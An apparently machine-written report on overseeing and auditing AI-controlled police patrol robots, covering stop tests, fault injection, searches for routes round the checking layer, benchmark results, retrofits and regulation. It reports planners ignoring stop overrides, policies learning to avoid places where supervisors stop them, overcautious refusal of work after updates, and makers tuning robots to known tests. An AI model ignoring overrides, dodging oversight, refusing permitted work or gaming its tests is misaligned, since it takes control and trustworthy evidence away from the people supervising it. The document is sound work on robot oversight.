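Alerts have to arrive early and include the reason for them. In Tempe, the software changed its classification repeatedly for several seconds before it sounded an alert. The patrol robot could slow down and call its supervisor whenever it reclassifies a nearby object three times within two seconds. The screen should then show the robot's position, the last few seconds of video, the policy's proposed action and the limit involved. Refusing the action should be as easy as approving it. The supervisor must also still be able to follow the rest of the mission. In an early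 version of Xu and colleagues' system, the map automatically zoomed in on a selected drone and followed it, and pilots reported that they lost sight of the wider mission. The final version moved the view more gently.

Because some calls will always overlap, a robot must be able to wait safely. *Reverse to Advance* proposes pausing only the robot that needs help while the others carry on. For the patrol robot, waiting should mean standing at the side of the pavement, clear of doorways and kerb ramps. If nobody answers a request to cross the street, the robot should treat this as a refusal. A queue of requests then reduces patrol time, but the supervisor has no reason to rush an approval.

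Regular drills can counteract complacency by exposing supervisors to failures more often. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers with cases in which the system is known to be wrong. The control station could insert a few invented requests into each shift, such as a proposal to cross in front of a van. No robot would move if the supervisor approved one, and the log would label each request as a drill. The force could also use the results to estimate the supervisor's error rate, which determines whether asking the supervisor improves the robot's decisions. If the results are poor, the force should change the workload or the display before it blames the supervisor. Otherwise, supervisors will learn to refuse every request.

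Finally, supervisors need protection when they stop a robot or refuse a request. The same source argues that overriding a system must not harm the career of someone working under a throughput target. A supervisor whose appraisal depends on completed patrols has a reason not to stop a robot, even if the written policy permits it. The force should therefore set no targets for approvals or distance walked, and should let supervisors refuse extra robots as well as unsafe crossings.

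The control station can enforce a limit on how many robots one supervisor oversees. Suppose a colleague goes home ill and the sergeant wants the remaining supervisor to take on a fifth robot. The station should treat this as loosening the limit, which requires consent from both the sergeant and the supervisor. If the supervisor declines, the fifth robot stays seated. If the supervisor agrees, the log records who asked for the change and why. If the supervisor then misses an alert, an investigator can hold the sergeant to account for the workload as well as the supervisor for missing it.

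## Testing and auditing a robot before an authority accepts it

A supervisor's quick reaction only helps if the robot stops when told to. The police force should therefore test the patrol robot against the contract before the final payment, while the maker still has a strong reason to fix whatever fails. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) warn in *Can AI be Auditable?* that an external audit after deployment can delay repairs considerably, and the fault may go on causing harm in the meantime.

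Before the first test, both sides sign a list of the tests, the limits and the number of trials, to keep anyone from relaxing a limit after seeing the results. The auditors also record the fingerprint of every software file on the robot before testing starts, so they can check that the maker delivers the version that passed.

### Looking for ways round the checking layer

Auditors inspect the robot first, because later test results mean little if commands can reach the motors unchecked. They open the robot, compare its circuit boards, cables and radio receivers with the maker's drawings, and list every program that can send a message to the motor controller. Yang and colleagues count hardware auditing among the tasks that have no counterpart in purely digital AI. The auditors then switch off the checking layer and try to send commands to the motors by every route. They should repeat this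 during start-up, during a software update and just after a crash, when some protections may not be running yet. They also record a genuine signed command and send it again an hour later to see whether the robot accepts it.

The robot passes if no joint moves at all and every command in the motor controller's record matches an entry in the checking layer's log. The maker may offer to close the route with a software setting, but the force should refuse that fix if another setting can reopen the route.

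### Stops and takeovers under load

A stop command that works on an idle robot may arrive late when the robot's computer and radio are busy. The auditors should therefore test stops at 1.5 metres a second with all cameras recording, a crowded radio channel, a low battery and the other three robots calling the same supervisor. A lamp beside the track lights up when the supervisor presses stop, and a separate camera films both the lamp and the robot, so the auditors can time the stop without relying on the robot's clock.

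The robot passes a trial if it stands still within 0.9 seconds and one metre, sits within 2.4 seconds, and stays seated until someone releases it. It also fails if it falls over or walks off when the task planner sends the next waypoint. An ignored stop command counts as a failure, even though there is no stopping time to measure.

To test a takeover, the supervisor asks for control while the robot walks past a dummy. The robot should pause, show the last few seconds of video and then follow only the supervisor's steering. If it swerves, the policy's proposals may still be reaching the motors alongside the supervisor's commands. The takeover also fails if two control stations both show that they are in control. When the supervisor hands control back, the robot should carry on from its new position without rushing back to its old path.

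### What a run of successful stops proves

If a robot fails to stop with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given *p* with 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be 5 per cent or less, which requires

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of one in 100, the success-run theorem gives the 299 trials that the specification requires, and for one in 1,000, 2,995. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025), which deals with AI inspection of medical devices, lists the theorem as an acceptable method for pass/fail tests.

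300 stops without a failure support only the claim that the robot fails to stop less than about 1 per cent of the time. If supervisors stop the four robots ten times a shift in total, a failure rate of 1 per cent would still mean one failed stop every ten shifts. At one trial a minute, 300 trials take five hours and 3,000 take 50. Fifty hours is reasonable for a function as important as stopping, although the force could hardly test every function so thoroughly.

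A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good robots. The force can reduce this problem by allowing a failure or two in a longer test that gives the same 95 per cent confidence:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to rule out a 1% failure rate | Chance that a robot failing once in 1,000 stops passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The force has to choose one of these rows before testing starts and limit repeat attempts. A robot that fails 1 per cent of its stops has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the first test by luck. Allowing the maker five attempts raises that chance to 22 per cent. The force should therefore allow another attempt only after the maker has found and fixed the cause of the failure.

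The measured distances also show how close the robot came to failing. If the longest of 300 stops took 99 centimetres, the robot has passed, but a slightly heavier battery might put it over the limit.

### From the test yard to the street

The calculation assumes independent trials, but 300 stops in one yard on one afternoon share the same asphalt, weather and radio reception. Suppose the robot spends a tenth of its patrol in an underpass where one stop in five fails, and never fails elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is then 2 per cent, twice the limit. More trials in the yard would not reveal this.

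Survey statisticians have a formula for observations that resemble each other. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply it to auditors who tend to miss the same faults, and with trials grouped by place it becomes

effective trials = total trials / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of trials in each place and ρ is the correlation between results from the same place. If ρ is 0.1, then 300 trials in ten places count as only about 77 independent ones, and a clean run rules out only failure rates above about 3.8 per cent. Ten trials in each of 30 places count as about 158 and bring that figure down to 1.9 per cent. The auditors have to assume a value for ρ, because a run without failures contains nothing from which to estimate it.

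Spreading trials over more places still doesn't help with a place or condition that nobody tested. If the force wants a 1 per cent limit for each of four conditions (dry ground, wet ground, slopes and a weak radio signal), it needs at least 299 trials in each, or 1,196 in total.

Auditors can use simulation to choose which situations to test on the real robot. A simulator could run 100,000 stops overnight, including ones in which a child runs out in front of the robot, which nobody should stage in a street. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) notes that many serious risks are too dangerous to test directly, but warns that simulators represent physics and human behaviour poorly, so safety results often fail to carry over to the real world. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), itself a simulation study, names friction, calibration drift and people nearby as sources of failures that a clean simulator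 doesn't produce. Simulated stops should therefore not count towards the 299. If the simulator predicts the longest stopping distances on a wet downhill ramp, the auditors should test the real robot on such a ramp.

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, a 2026 benchmark of language models that control a humanoid, combines the two kinds of test sensibly. It starts with text commands and invented sensor readings, then runs more than 1,000 scenarios per model with simulated sensors, delays and occasional tool failures. Trials on a physical Unitree G1 then check whether the simulated results hold. Every stage uses the same scoring, so the results are comparable. The patrol robot's auditors could likewise use the simulator to predict 20 stopping distances, then measure them on the robot, and stop relying on the simulator if its predictions are off by more than ten centimetres.

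The simulator can also be at fault, for example in how it calculates contact between objects. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) audits robot benchmarks for such errors and stores the random seed and every motor command of each run so that others can replay it exactly. The maker should give the authority the same records for its simulated tests.

### Injecting faults and cutting the link

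The auditors next break parts of the robot on purpose, in a closed yard with dummies as pedestrians:

| What the auditors do | Pass | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| freeze the policy's computer | stands still within 0.7 seconds | keeps following the last command |
| switch off the checking layer | stands still within 0.7 seconds | takes further steps towards the waypoint |
| cover a camera | slows down, calls the supervisor, logs the fault | walks on at full speed |
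| shift the satellite position by 3 metres | notices the jump and stops | leaves the route while the log places it on the route |
| fill the recorder's storage | finishes no further waypoints and reports the fault | patrols on without a record |

The 0.7 seconds are the motor controller's 0.2-second timer plus half a second of braking on dry ground. Accidents often involve more than one fault, so the auditors can also test all ten pairs of these five faults.

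Auditors should test the robot's response to radio faults by cutting the link completely, then cutting it in one direction only, then delaying every message by two seconds. Each time, the robot should slow down, stand still and sit at the times in its specification. It should walk no more than two metres before it first stands still. The auditors should repeat these tests at the edge of a mock crossing and halfway across it. When the fault occurs halfway across, the robot should continue to the kerb.

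When the connection returns, a control station that stored commands during the interruption may send them all at once, and the robot may obey an order to walk that is 30 seconds old. The robot passes the test if it rejects the outdated commands and waits for a new one.

### Reconstructing an incident from the log

To test the audit trail, the auditors stage an incident and ask people who didn't see it to work out what happened. For example, the sergeant withdraws an order, an injected fault makes the station keep sending waypoints, and the supervisor takes over slightly too late to stop the robot bumping into a dummy. Two teams each receive the log and its manual, and may not ask the maker for help.

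Two teams have to establish from the log who gave and withdrew the order, which software was running, who was in control and whether the supervisor had time to intervene. They should also be asked one question the log can't answer, such as why the policy turned left. The log passes if both teams get the facts right, time events to within 0.1 seconds and recognise the question they can't answer. It fails if they confidently name different causes, or if they can't read it without the manufacturer's engineer. The auditors should also give each team a copy with a minute missing, to see whether they notice the gap.

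A third team could work only from witness statements. If it does equally well, the log has added little. Even a small comparison like this would be useful to other forces.

### What EmbodiedGovBench measures

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the team that developed the four-outcome gate for robot actions, covers some of these properties. It defines seven things to measure: unauthorised actions, behaviour under degraded conditions, recovery from failures, whether rules remain valid in new surroundings, safety after upgrades, response to human overrides and completeness of the audit trail.

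The experiment used 125 simulated household scenarios and four planners. The affordance planner chooses actions it estimates it can carry out. The task-only planner aims only to complete the task. The code-writing planner produces short programs. The governed planner is the task-only planner with a log and added checks for permissions, software versions and degraded conditions.

| | Affordance planner | Task-only planner | Code-writing planner | Governed planner |
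|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 89.6% | 89.6% | 88.0% | 69.6% |
| Overrides detected | 0% | 0% | 56% | 100% |
| Overrides obeyed | 0% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Upgrades detected | 68% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Permission violations after upgrades | 28% | 50% | 46.7% | 0% |
| Audit completeness in the test of unauthorised actions (maximum 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overall score (maximum 1) | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

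Three planners completed nearly the same share of tasks overall but differed widely in how well people could control them, so a demonstration of successful patrols is poor evidence that people can control a robot. In the override scenarios, the affordance and task-only planners completed every task, while the governed planner completed 52 per cent. Some of those overrides were orders to stop, so a perfect completion rate suggests that a planner ignored them.

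The scores also show that a badly chosen measure can hide a failure. The two planners that ignored every override scored a response delay of zero, which looks better than the governed planner's 0.5. The affordance planner still reached 0.72 overall. A police force should therefore require a robot to pass every test rather than accept an average score.

Even the governed planner had difficulty with upgrades. It detected all of them and broke no permissions, but scored only 0.32 out of 1 for adapting its plans to the new permissions. A patrol robot with this weakness might be safe after an update but still refuse much of its work.

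The benchmark is weaker evidence about real robots. All four planners are simplified simulations, and two of them imitate published systems. The governed planner has a component for almost everything the benchmark tests, so much of its lead follows from its design. Qin and colleagues added the two imitations partly to answer this criticism. They also wrote the rules that determine the right responses, and no independent experts checked them. The experiment did not test fleets or whether rules transfer to new surroundings. All four planners scored almost perfectly on recovery while completing fewer than half of the recovery tasks, which the team attributes to scenarios that were not demanding enough. The paper also reports the code-writing planner's detection of degraded conditions as 40 per cent in one place and 88 per cent in another.

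Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown a high score predicts fewer incidents in service. The benchmark helps find missing functions before delivery, but the force can't use its score as an acceptance result.

### The audit of a hospital robot

In 2022, Bharadhwaj proposed auditing robot learning for safety and compliance during deployment, in a paper included in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems. In *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026) applied an audit framework to robots that clean ventilation systems in hospitals in the European Union and use reinforcement learning for control.

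One method turns duties under the AI Act, including risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale, into concrete audit criteria and working practices for each stage of the robot's life. It must also account for the Machinery Regulation and rules specific to the field of use. Responsibility is divided among several organisations, so an auditor can't get all the evidence from any one of them.

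Lucaj and colleagues found that auditing helped with compliance and improved the system when it started early. However, the audit could not guarantee from simulation results that the robot would be safe in a real hospital. They conclude that existing audit methods are insufficient for such robots because those methods were designed mainly for software and for models trained on labelled examples. The learned policy is also opaque, which makes auditing harder.

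This supports two parts of the acceptance procedure: involving auditors while the force is still writing the specification, and insisting on physical trials. But a cleaning robot in a ventilation system presumably meets few passers-by, so one successful application there is weak evidence of how well the framework would work on a crowded pavement.

### Who should audit, and with what access

The maker should test its own robot first, because its engineers can find and fix faults fastest. But Verma and colleagues note that outsiders don't regard internal audits as independent, partly because companies rarely publish the results. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) say third-party audits are expensive but especially useful for higher-risk applications. Under the AI Act, some high-risk systems are assessed by notified bodies, which are independent organisations designated by member states.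 *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) also describes self-assessment by the maker. Both kinds of assessment cover the law's requirements, so the force still has to test its own stopping distances and route limits.

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that independence is a matter of degree. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. In most outside audits of algorithms, the auditor is a separate company paid by the organisation it audits. On control, this arrangement ranks below one in which another party appoints and pays the auditor.

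Shared components matter because they produce shared blind spots. Suppose the robot's vision software and the auditor's software each miss 10 per cent of people. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person 1 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to

0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5 per cent

An auditor who tests the patrol robot only in the maker's simulator will miss whatever the simulator leaves out, just as the maker will. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, a conventional internal audit of a software agent, using a second agent and the provider's logs, finds only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on values they assumed, and a person standing beside a robot with a tape measure should find a much larger share.

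The police force isn't fully independent either, particularly if its chief has already announced the robot to the press. Its outside oversight body should therefore appoint the auditors and pay them from a budget that doesn't depend on the result. The auditors need a robot they may open and damage, the exact software intended for the street, the source code of the checking layer, the policy file and its training records, the complete logs, and interviews with engineers and supervisors. To protect trade secrets, the maker can require the auditors to read the code in a secure room, but it can't refuse them access.

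The auditors should also keep some of their scenarios secret. Qin and colleagues warn that developers could optimise a robot for the measurements and still leave it hard to govern in practice. If the maker knows that every test dummy will approach from the left, the robot can pass without being safe on the right.

### Repeating the tests after an update

*ARC* (2026), a proposed governance scheme for working robots, calls the need for repeat tests the "static certification problem". It points out that a robot that learns on site or receives updates may be substantively different 90 days after its assessment, and it makes permission to operate depend on current performance. This is a useful addition to testing but can't replace it, because normal patrols contain too few emergencies.

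The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which raises the question of when a changed system is still the same one. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) examines that question. The police force can avoid it with a contract that requires new tests before the robot returns to the street if any software fingerprint changes.

After a model update, the auditors repeat every step, starting with the search for bypasses. Old stop trials don't count for the new policy, even if the checking layer is unchanged, because the robot may now lean further forward or take longer steps when the stop command arrives. The four sets of 299 trials take about 20 hours, so the maker has good reason to combine small updates. One robot should use the new version for a week before the other three receive it, and the auditors should check that the force can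 restore the old version.

Comparing the two versions gives limited information. Suppose the old version failed one of 300 stops and the new one fails three of 300. If they were equally reliable, at least three of the four failures would still fall on the new version about 31 per cent of the time. The new version therefore has to meet the original limit on its own.

Between updates, some checks can run automatically. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* describes ETSI TS 104008, a technical specification for turning legal requirements into measurable criteria and monitoring them continuously. For the patrol robot, the criteria could include stopping times and gaps in the log. The force should repeat the physical tests once a year even if nothing has changed, because joints and batteries wear out.

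### Acceptance checklist for the patrol robot

The force accepts the robot only if it passes every item:

- With the checking layer off, no route moves a joint, and the motor record contains no unapproved command.
- On dry ground, on wet ground, on slopes and with a weak radio signal, it completes 299 stops without a failure, or 473 with at most one if both sides agreed this beforehand. The trials cover at least 30 places.
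- In every takeover trial, only one person controls the robot, and no policy proposal reaches the motors.
- It reaches the required state after each injected fault and each pair of faults.
- After losing contact, it stands still within two metres, or continues to the kerb if it is on a crossing, and it rejects old commands on reconnection.
- Two outside teams reconstruct the staged incident correctly from the log alone and notice the missing minute.
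- The software fingerprints match those of the tested version, and any change starts the procedure again.

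## Adding command and records to robots already in service

Acceptance tests come too late for robots already in service. Suppose a force owns four older versions of the patrol robot, with the same body and speed but no checking layer and no log except video. Some of what is missing is easy to add, some requires the maker's help, and nobody can add the rest. If the force could add all of it at a reasonable price, there would be little reason to insist on building it in.

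### Which functions an authority can add

| Function | Can the force add it later? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter rules on where and when the robot works | yes, at once | needs only an order |
| Outside stop radio | usually | uses the robot's existing stop |
| External recorder | usually | has its own clock, camera and position sensor |
| Command gateway | often | sits between the control station and the task planner |
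| Complete coverage of the routes to the motors | only with the maker's help | a new part doesn't close old routes |
| Policy trained with interruption in mind | only by retraining | the habits are in the policy's parameters |
| Records of past training | no | nobody can log what nobody saved |

A stop radio is a receiver that triggers the robot's existing stop when the supervisor presses a button. It needs no access to the policy. But if an older robot's only stop is a power cut, pressing the button makes the robot collapse. The receiver also adds delay. If it adds 0.2 seconds, a robot walking at 1.5 metres a second takes 1.1 seconds and about 1.28 metres to stop, which exceeds both limits in the specification. To meet them, the force would have to reduce its walking speed to 0.9 metres a second.

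An external recorder would have shown when the robot in the car-park accident began to veer and how fast it was moving. It would not have recorded the waypoint or the policy's 40 proposals, so investigators could not have told whether the planner or the policy had gone wrong.

A command gateway checks each order and records who gave it. It could refuse an order to enter a school yard, but it would not have prevented the veer into the ramp, because nobody had ordered that move. Qin and colleagues distinguish regimentation, which blocks a forbidden action in advance, from sanctioning, which penalises it afterwards, a distinction they borrow from research on software agents. A force that adds only a recorder has to rely on sanctioning, which cannot prevent an injury such as a cyclist's broken wrist.

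Complete coverage is much harder to add, because the maker would have to change the motor controller or, on some robots, replace it. A robot that has learned to avoid streets where supervisors stop it will also keep avoiding them after the force installs a better stop button.

If nobody noted which recordings were used to train version 3 of a robot, no device added later can recover that information. The maker can retrain the robot from documented data, but the new record will cover only the new version and won't explain the old version's accidents.

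### Tesla's recall of December 2023

The best-documented attempt to add human command to machines already in service comes from cars. Tesla's Autopilot combined automatic steering with cruise control and required the driver to stay attentive and ready to take over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had been investigating it since 2021. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for what Autopilot allowed.

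On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering 2,031,220 cars, which it carried out through a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

- an optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull instead of two, and makes the car slow down noticeably if the driver cancels the steering by accident
- stricter attention checks near traffic controls away from highways
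- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts
- a one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera is available
- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in two models

Tesla stated in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". According to Electrek (2024), the company agreed to add warnings but did not agree with NHTSA's findings about driver monitoring.

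The update spread quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had dealt with 89.7 per cent of the cars by the end of March 2024 and 98.8 per cent by the end of 2025.

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Its preliminary count was 20 crashes of cars with the update installed. Nine cars hit something or someone ahead, six lost traction, and five crashed after the driver accidentally cancelled the automatic steering while cruise control stayed on. The document opening the query lists no injuries.

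Twenty crashes could be a large improvement or none, depending on how far the cars had driven, so NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot in use, with and without the update. NHTSA also tested the software directly and, with the cabin camera covered, found no difference between the old and new versions in when the warnings began. In cars already on the road, the one-pull setting was off by default, and drivers could change it while driving. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2024) that he found it hard to believe much analysis had gone into showing that the changes would improve safety.

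Tesla later changed the sensitivity of one of the new checks. It also released updates outside the recall, including one meant to reduce crashes on wet roads, so a later fall in crashes would be hard to attribute to the recall. Crash counts also depend partly on Tesla's own reports, and in August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of whether Tesla was submitting them on time (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025).

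As of November 2026, NHTSA did not appear to have published a conclusion to the recall query it had opened more than two and a half years earlier. Tesla had meanwhile stopped offering Autopilot to new customers.

### What carries over to robots

A police force has to work with the hardware it already has. An older patrol robot may lack a sensor that a new limit requires, just as some Tesla cars lacked a usable cabin camera and needed a different suspension threshold. The force should also make sure nobody can switch off an addition for convenience. It can do this more easily than Tesla because it owns its robots and can lock the setting.

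The recall mainly changed how the car monitored and warned its driver, so it is weak evidence about correcting a learned policy. A patrol robot can also stand still when its supervisor doesn't respond, which is much safer on a pavement than on a motorway.

A small fleet will rarely have enough accidents to measure a retrofit's effect on safety. Suppose the four robots have ten near misses in 10,000 kilometres before the retrofit and six in the same distance afterwards. Each period takes about two months if the robots walk nonstop for eight hours a day. Even if the retrofit made no difference, there would be about a 23 per cent chance that six or fewer of the 16 near misses fell in the second period. The force should therefore rely mainly on direct tests, such as measuring stopping distances, and pool its incident counts with other forces.

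Waymo's driverless taxis are a closer match, because one company owns the fleet and the software does the driving. In 2025, some of them stopped for school buses but drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo describes this fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo said it had repaired the affected vehicles by 17 November, but the Austin school district reported another citation after the repair, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had occurred after the fix. In Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

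Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the violations, according to Good Morning America, so the district could document them without Waymo's logs. But when authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, the company declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A police force that rents its robots should make sure the contract lets it order them off the street.

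Retrofits seem to work better on narrow technical faults. Complaints about a power-steering fault in Teslas fell after a software update, according to The EV Report. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an inquiry into a feature that lets owners move a Tesla short distances by phone. Tesla had improved its detection of obstacles and blocked cameras, and the incidents were rare and caused no reported injuries, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. But a closed inquiry is weak evidence that a fix worked, because NHTSA also closes inquiries when the hazard looks small. It gave that reason for closing an inquiry into unexpected braking, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

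Police and military robots have been retrofitted, but there appear to be no published measurements from before and after the changes. In the 1990s, the US Army cleared mines in Bosnia with tanks it had converted to remote control. Converting them was simpler than retrofitting a learning robot, because a tank with no crew does nothing until somebody sends a command.

Equipment added to an older robot can provide less information than a built-in function, as American drone rules show. Most drones that need registration, including police drones, must broadcast their identity and position, and owners of older drones can attach a module that does this. A drone with the function built in also broadcasts the location of its control station. The module broadcasts the take-off point instead, which no longer shows where the pilot is if the pilot moves away during the flight.

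### The case against building in

A city that wants four robots has little influence over a company that sells thousands to warehouses. It has to buy a catalogue model, and a special design could cost far more, arrive years later and work less reliably. The city can still reject any model whose maker won't disclose the routes by which commands reach the motors. Ten forces that order together can make a locked motor controller a condition of sale.

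The strongest objection is that a force learns what it needs only by using the robot. An engineer could write "stop for school buses" into a specification without foreseeing a car that stops and then leaves too early. A force that specifies everything beforehand will probably pay for log fields that nobody reads and omit one that it needs after the first accident. But experience mostly changes which limits and log fields a force wants, and the force can change those later only if the robot already has a system for enforcing limits and keeping records. Adding a rule about car-park ramps takes minutes if the robot has a checking layer, but without one the force may be unable to enforce the rule even if it understands the problem perfectly.

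An add-on from another supplier is also more independent. That supplier has no reason to hide the robot's faults and is less likely to share the blind spots of the robot's maker. A maker that holds the only record can withhold part of it. These are good reasons to add an outside recorder even to a robot with a full internal log. But the add-on still depends on connections that the robot's maker built in. It can record the policy's proposals only if the robot makes them available, and it can block commands only if it sits on the route to the motors.

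Early standards can also lock in bad designs. Factory rules accept a power cut as an emergency stop, but cutting power makes a legged robot fall. Car standards have a similar problem with Tesla's Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin in September 2026 without a conventional steering wheel or brake pedal. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) examines how far Tesla's certification relied on treating some federal standards as inapplicable. A detailed standard written for today's police robots could likewise force later makers to copy them. It should therefore prescribe results, such as standing still within one metre, and leave the mechanism open. However, an open standard may let makers omit hardware that a software update cannot add later, such as a steering wheel in the Cybercab.

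A reasonable middle course is to build in standard interfaces and leave room for later modules. The contract could require these connections:

- a stop input with a known maximum delay
- a read-only port for sensor readings, policy proposals, motor commands and software fingerprints
- a motor controller that obeys only the approved checking layer, with a key that the authority can replace if it changes supplier
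- spare power and mounting points for later equipment

The US Army has published interface profiles for ground robots for more than a decade so that it can combine controllers and equipment from different suppliers. Outsiders can also do a lot through connections that already exist. Openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance system, works with more than 325 car models this way. But an attacker could also use a port that lets another company's device steer, so the port needs authentication. The interface must also suit the robot's policy, because one that carries only speed and direction is useless for a policy that sets joint angles directly.

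The single route to the motors, the data connections, training with interruptions and the training records have to come first. Outside recorders, most limits and improved displays can be added later, as can the checking layer if the motor controller is ready for it. The claim that command and auditability must come first is therefore too broad.

### The AI Act's deadline for systems already in use

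Article 111 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems that are already on the market or in service when the high-risk duties begin. Normally, the duties apply to such a system only if its design changes significantly after that date. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. The July 2026 amendment postponed the start of the duties, and therefore the cut-off for older systems, to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2028 for products.

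Suppose the force adds software that compares faces in recorded video with a watch list. If it puts the software into service in November 2027, it has until August 2030 to comply. If it waits until January 2028, the duties apply at once.

An older system that changes significantly after the cut-off also appears to lose the extra time, so a force might postpone retraining a faulty model to avoid bringing the duties forward. Adding a stop radio or an external recorder probably doesn't count as a significant change to the AI system's design, but retraining the model might. The force should ask the regulator and make the safety improvement anyway.

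Article 111 has little effect on patrol robots without such software, because the AI Act's high-risk duties probably don't apply to them directly. A force that waits for the 2030 deadline may therefore find that it doesn't cover these robots.

### Governance lag

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) argues that robots with AI may spread faster than public institutions can observe them, interpret their effects and respond. Liu builds on the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone fully knows its consequences and hardest to control once they are visible.

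Liu divides the delay into three parts. Observational lag is the time until authorities can reliably see where robots work and what they change. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, such as a new enforceable duty or a formal review. A public statement doesn't count as a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time until support reaches the workers and regions that lose out.

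The Tesla case fits the idea of institutional lag fairly well, because reaching a recall took much longer than installing the software. The recall came 28 months after NHTSA opened its first investigation in August 2021. The software then reached nine in ten cars in less than four months.

But Liu's argument is mostly about jobs and wages, not police or army robots. The argument is also conceptual. Liu does not measure whether the gap is growing and concedes that direct data on the spread of general-purpose robots are thin. If these robots spread slowly, institutions will have more time than Liu fears.

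Liu's proposed remedies are still useful. Liu wants large users to report each system's model version, provider, integrator, site and operating hours, and crossing certain thresholds to trigger a formal review automatically. For police robots, a public register could contain the same details, and a review could start whenever a force doubles its fleet or stops per kilometre rise by 20 per cent. Liu's thresholds are only illustrations, and both they and the ones suggested here would need testing.

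### Restrict, retrofit, retrain or retire

A force that already owns robots should first restrict how it uses them, because it can do that the same day. This means taking the older patrol robots off crossings and crowded streets, limiting them to 0.9 metres a second, and sending with them an officer who can reach the physical stop button.

Waymo followed a similar sequence in 2026. According to its recall report to NHTSA, it restricted freeway driving because of problems around construction zones, began updating the software on 16 June and began to resume freeway service on 25 June. In another recall, covering 3,791 driving systems, Waymo told NHTSA that every affected vehicle had received an interim remedy before the final one.

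While the restrictions are in force, auditors put one robot through the acceptance tests, starting with the search for routes round any checking layer. The results determine the next step:

| What the auditors find | Decision | Condition for returning to full service |
|---|---|---|
| The stop works but is slow, orders are anonymous, or there is no outside record | retrofit | the new function passes its tests, and users can't switch it off |
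| Commands can bypass the checks, and the maker can close the route | retrofit by the maker | a second search finds no bypass |
| The policy crowds people, or avoids places where supervisors stop it | retrain | the new version passes every acceptance test and has complete training records |
| Nobody can close a bypass, or the maker refuses to help or no longer exists | retire | none |

If a robot needs both a retrofit and retraining, the force should install the retrofit first, because the new stop and recorder will provide better data for the training. If the maker has lost the old training data, retraining amounts to buying a new policy for the old robot, and the force should compare its price with that of a new robot.

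Restrictions also need an end date, perhaps six months away, or the force will get used to them and never fix the robots. By that date, the force should know whether the restricted robot is still worth running. A patrol robot that walks slowly, avoids crowds and needs an officer beside it doesn't save officers any time, so the public loses very little if the force retires it.

Before a retired robot leaves the building, the force should copy its logs and software files and keep them for the rest of the retention period, because someone may still complain about its last patrol. It should then erase the video and the signing keys from the robot. If the force sells the robot, it should tell the buyer about any bypass that the auditors found.
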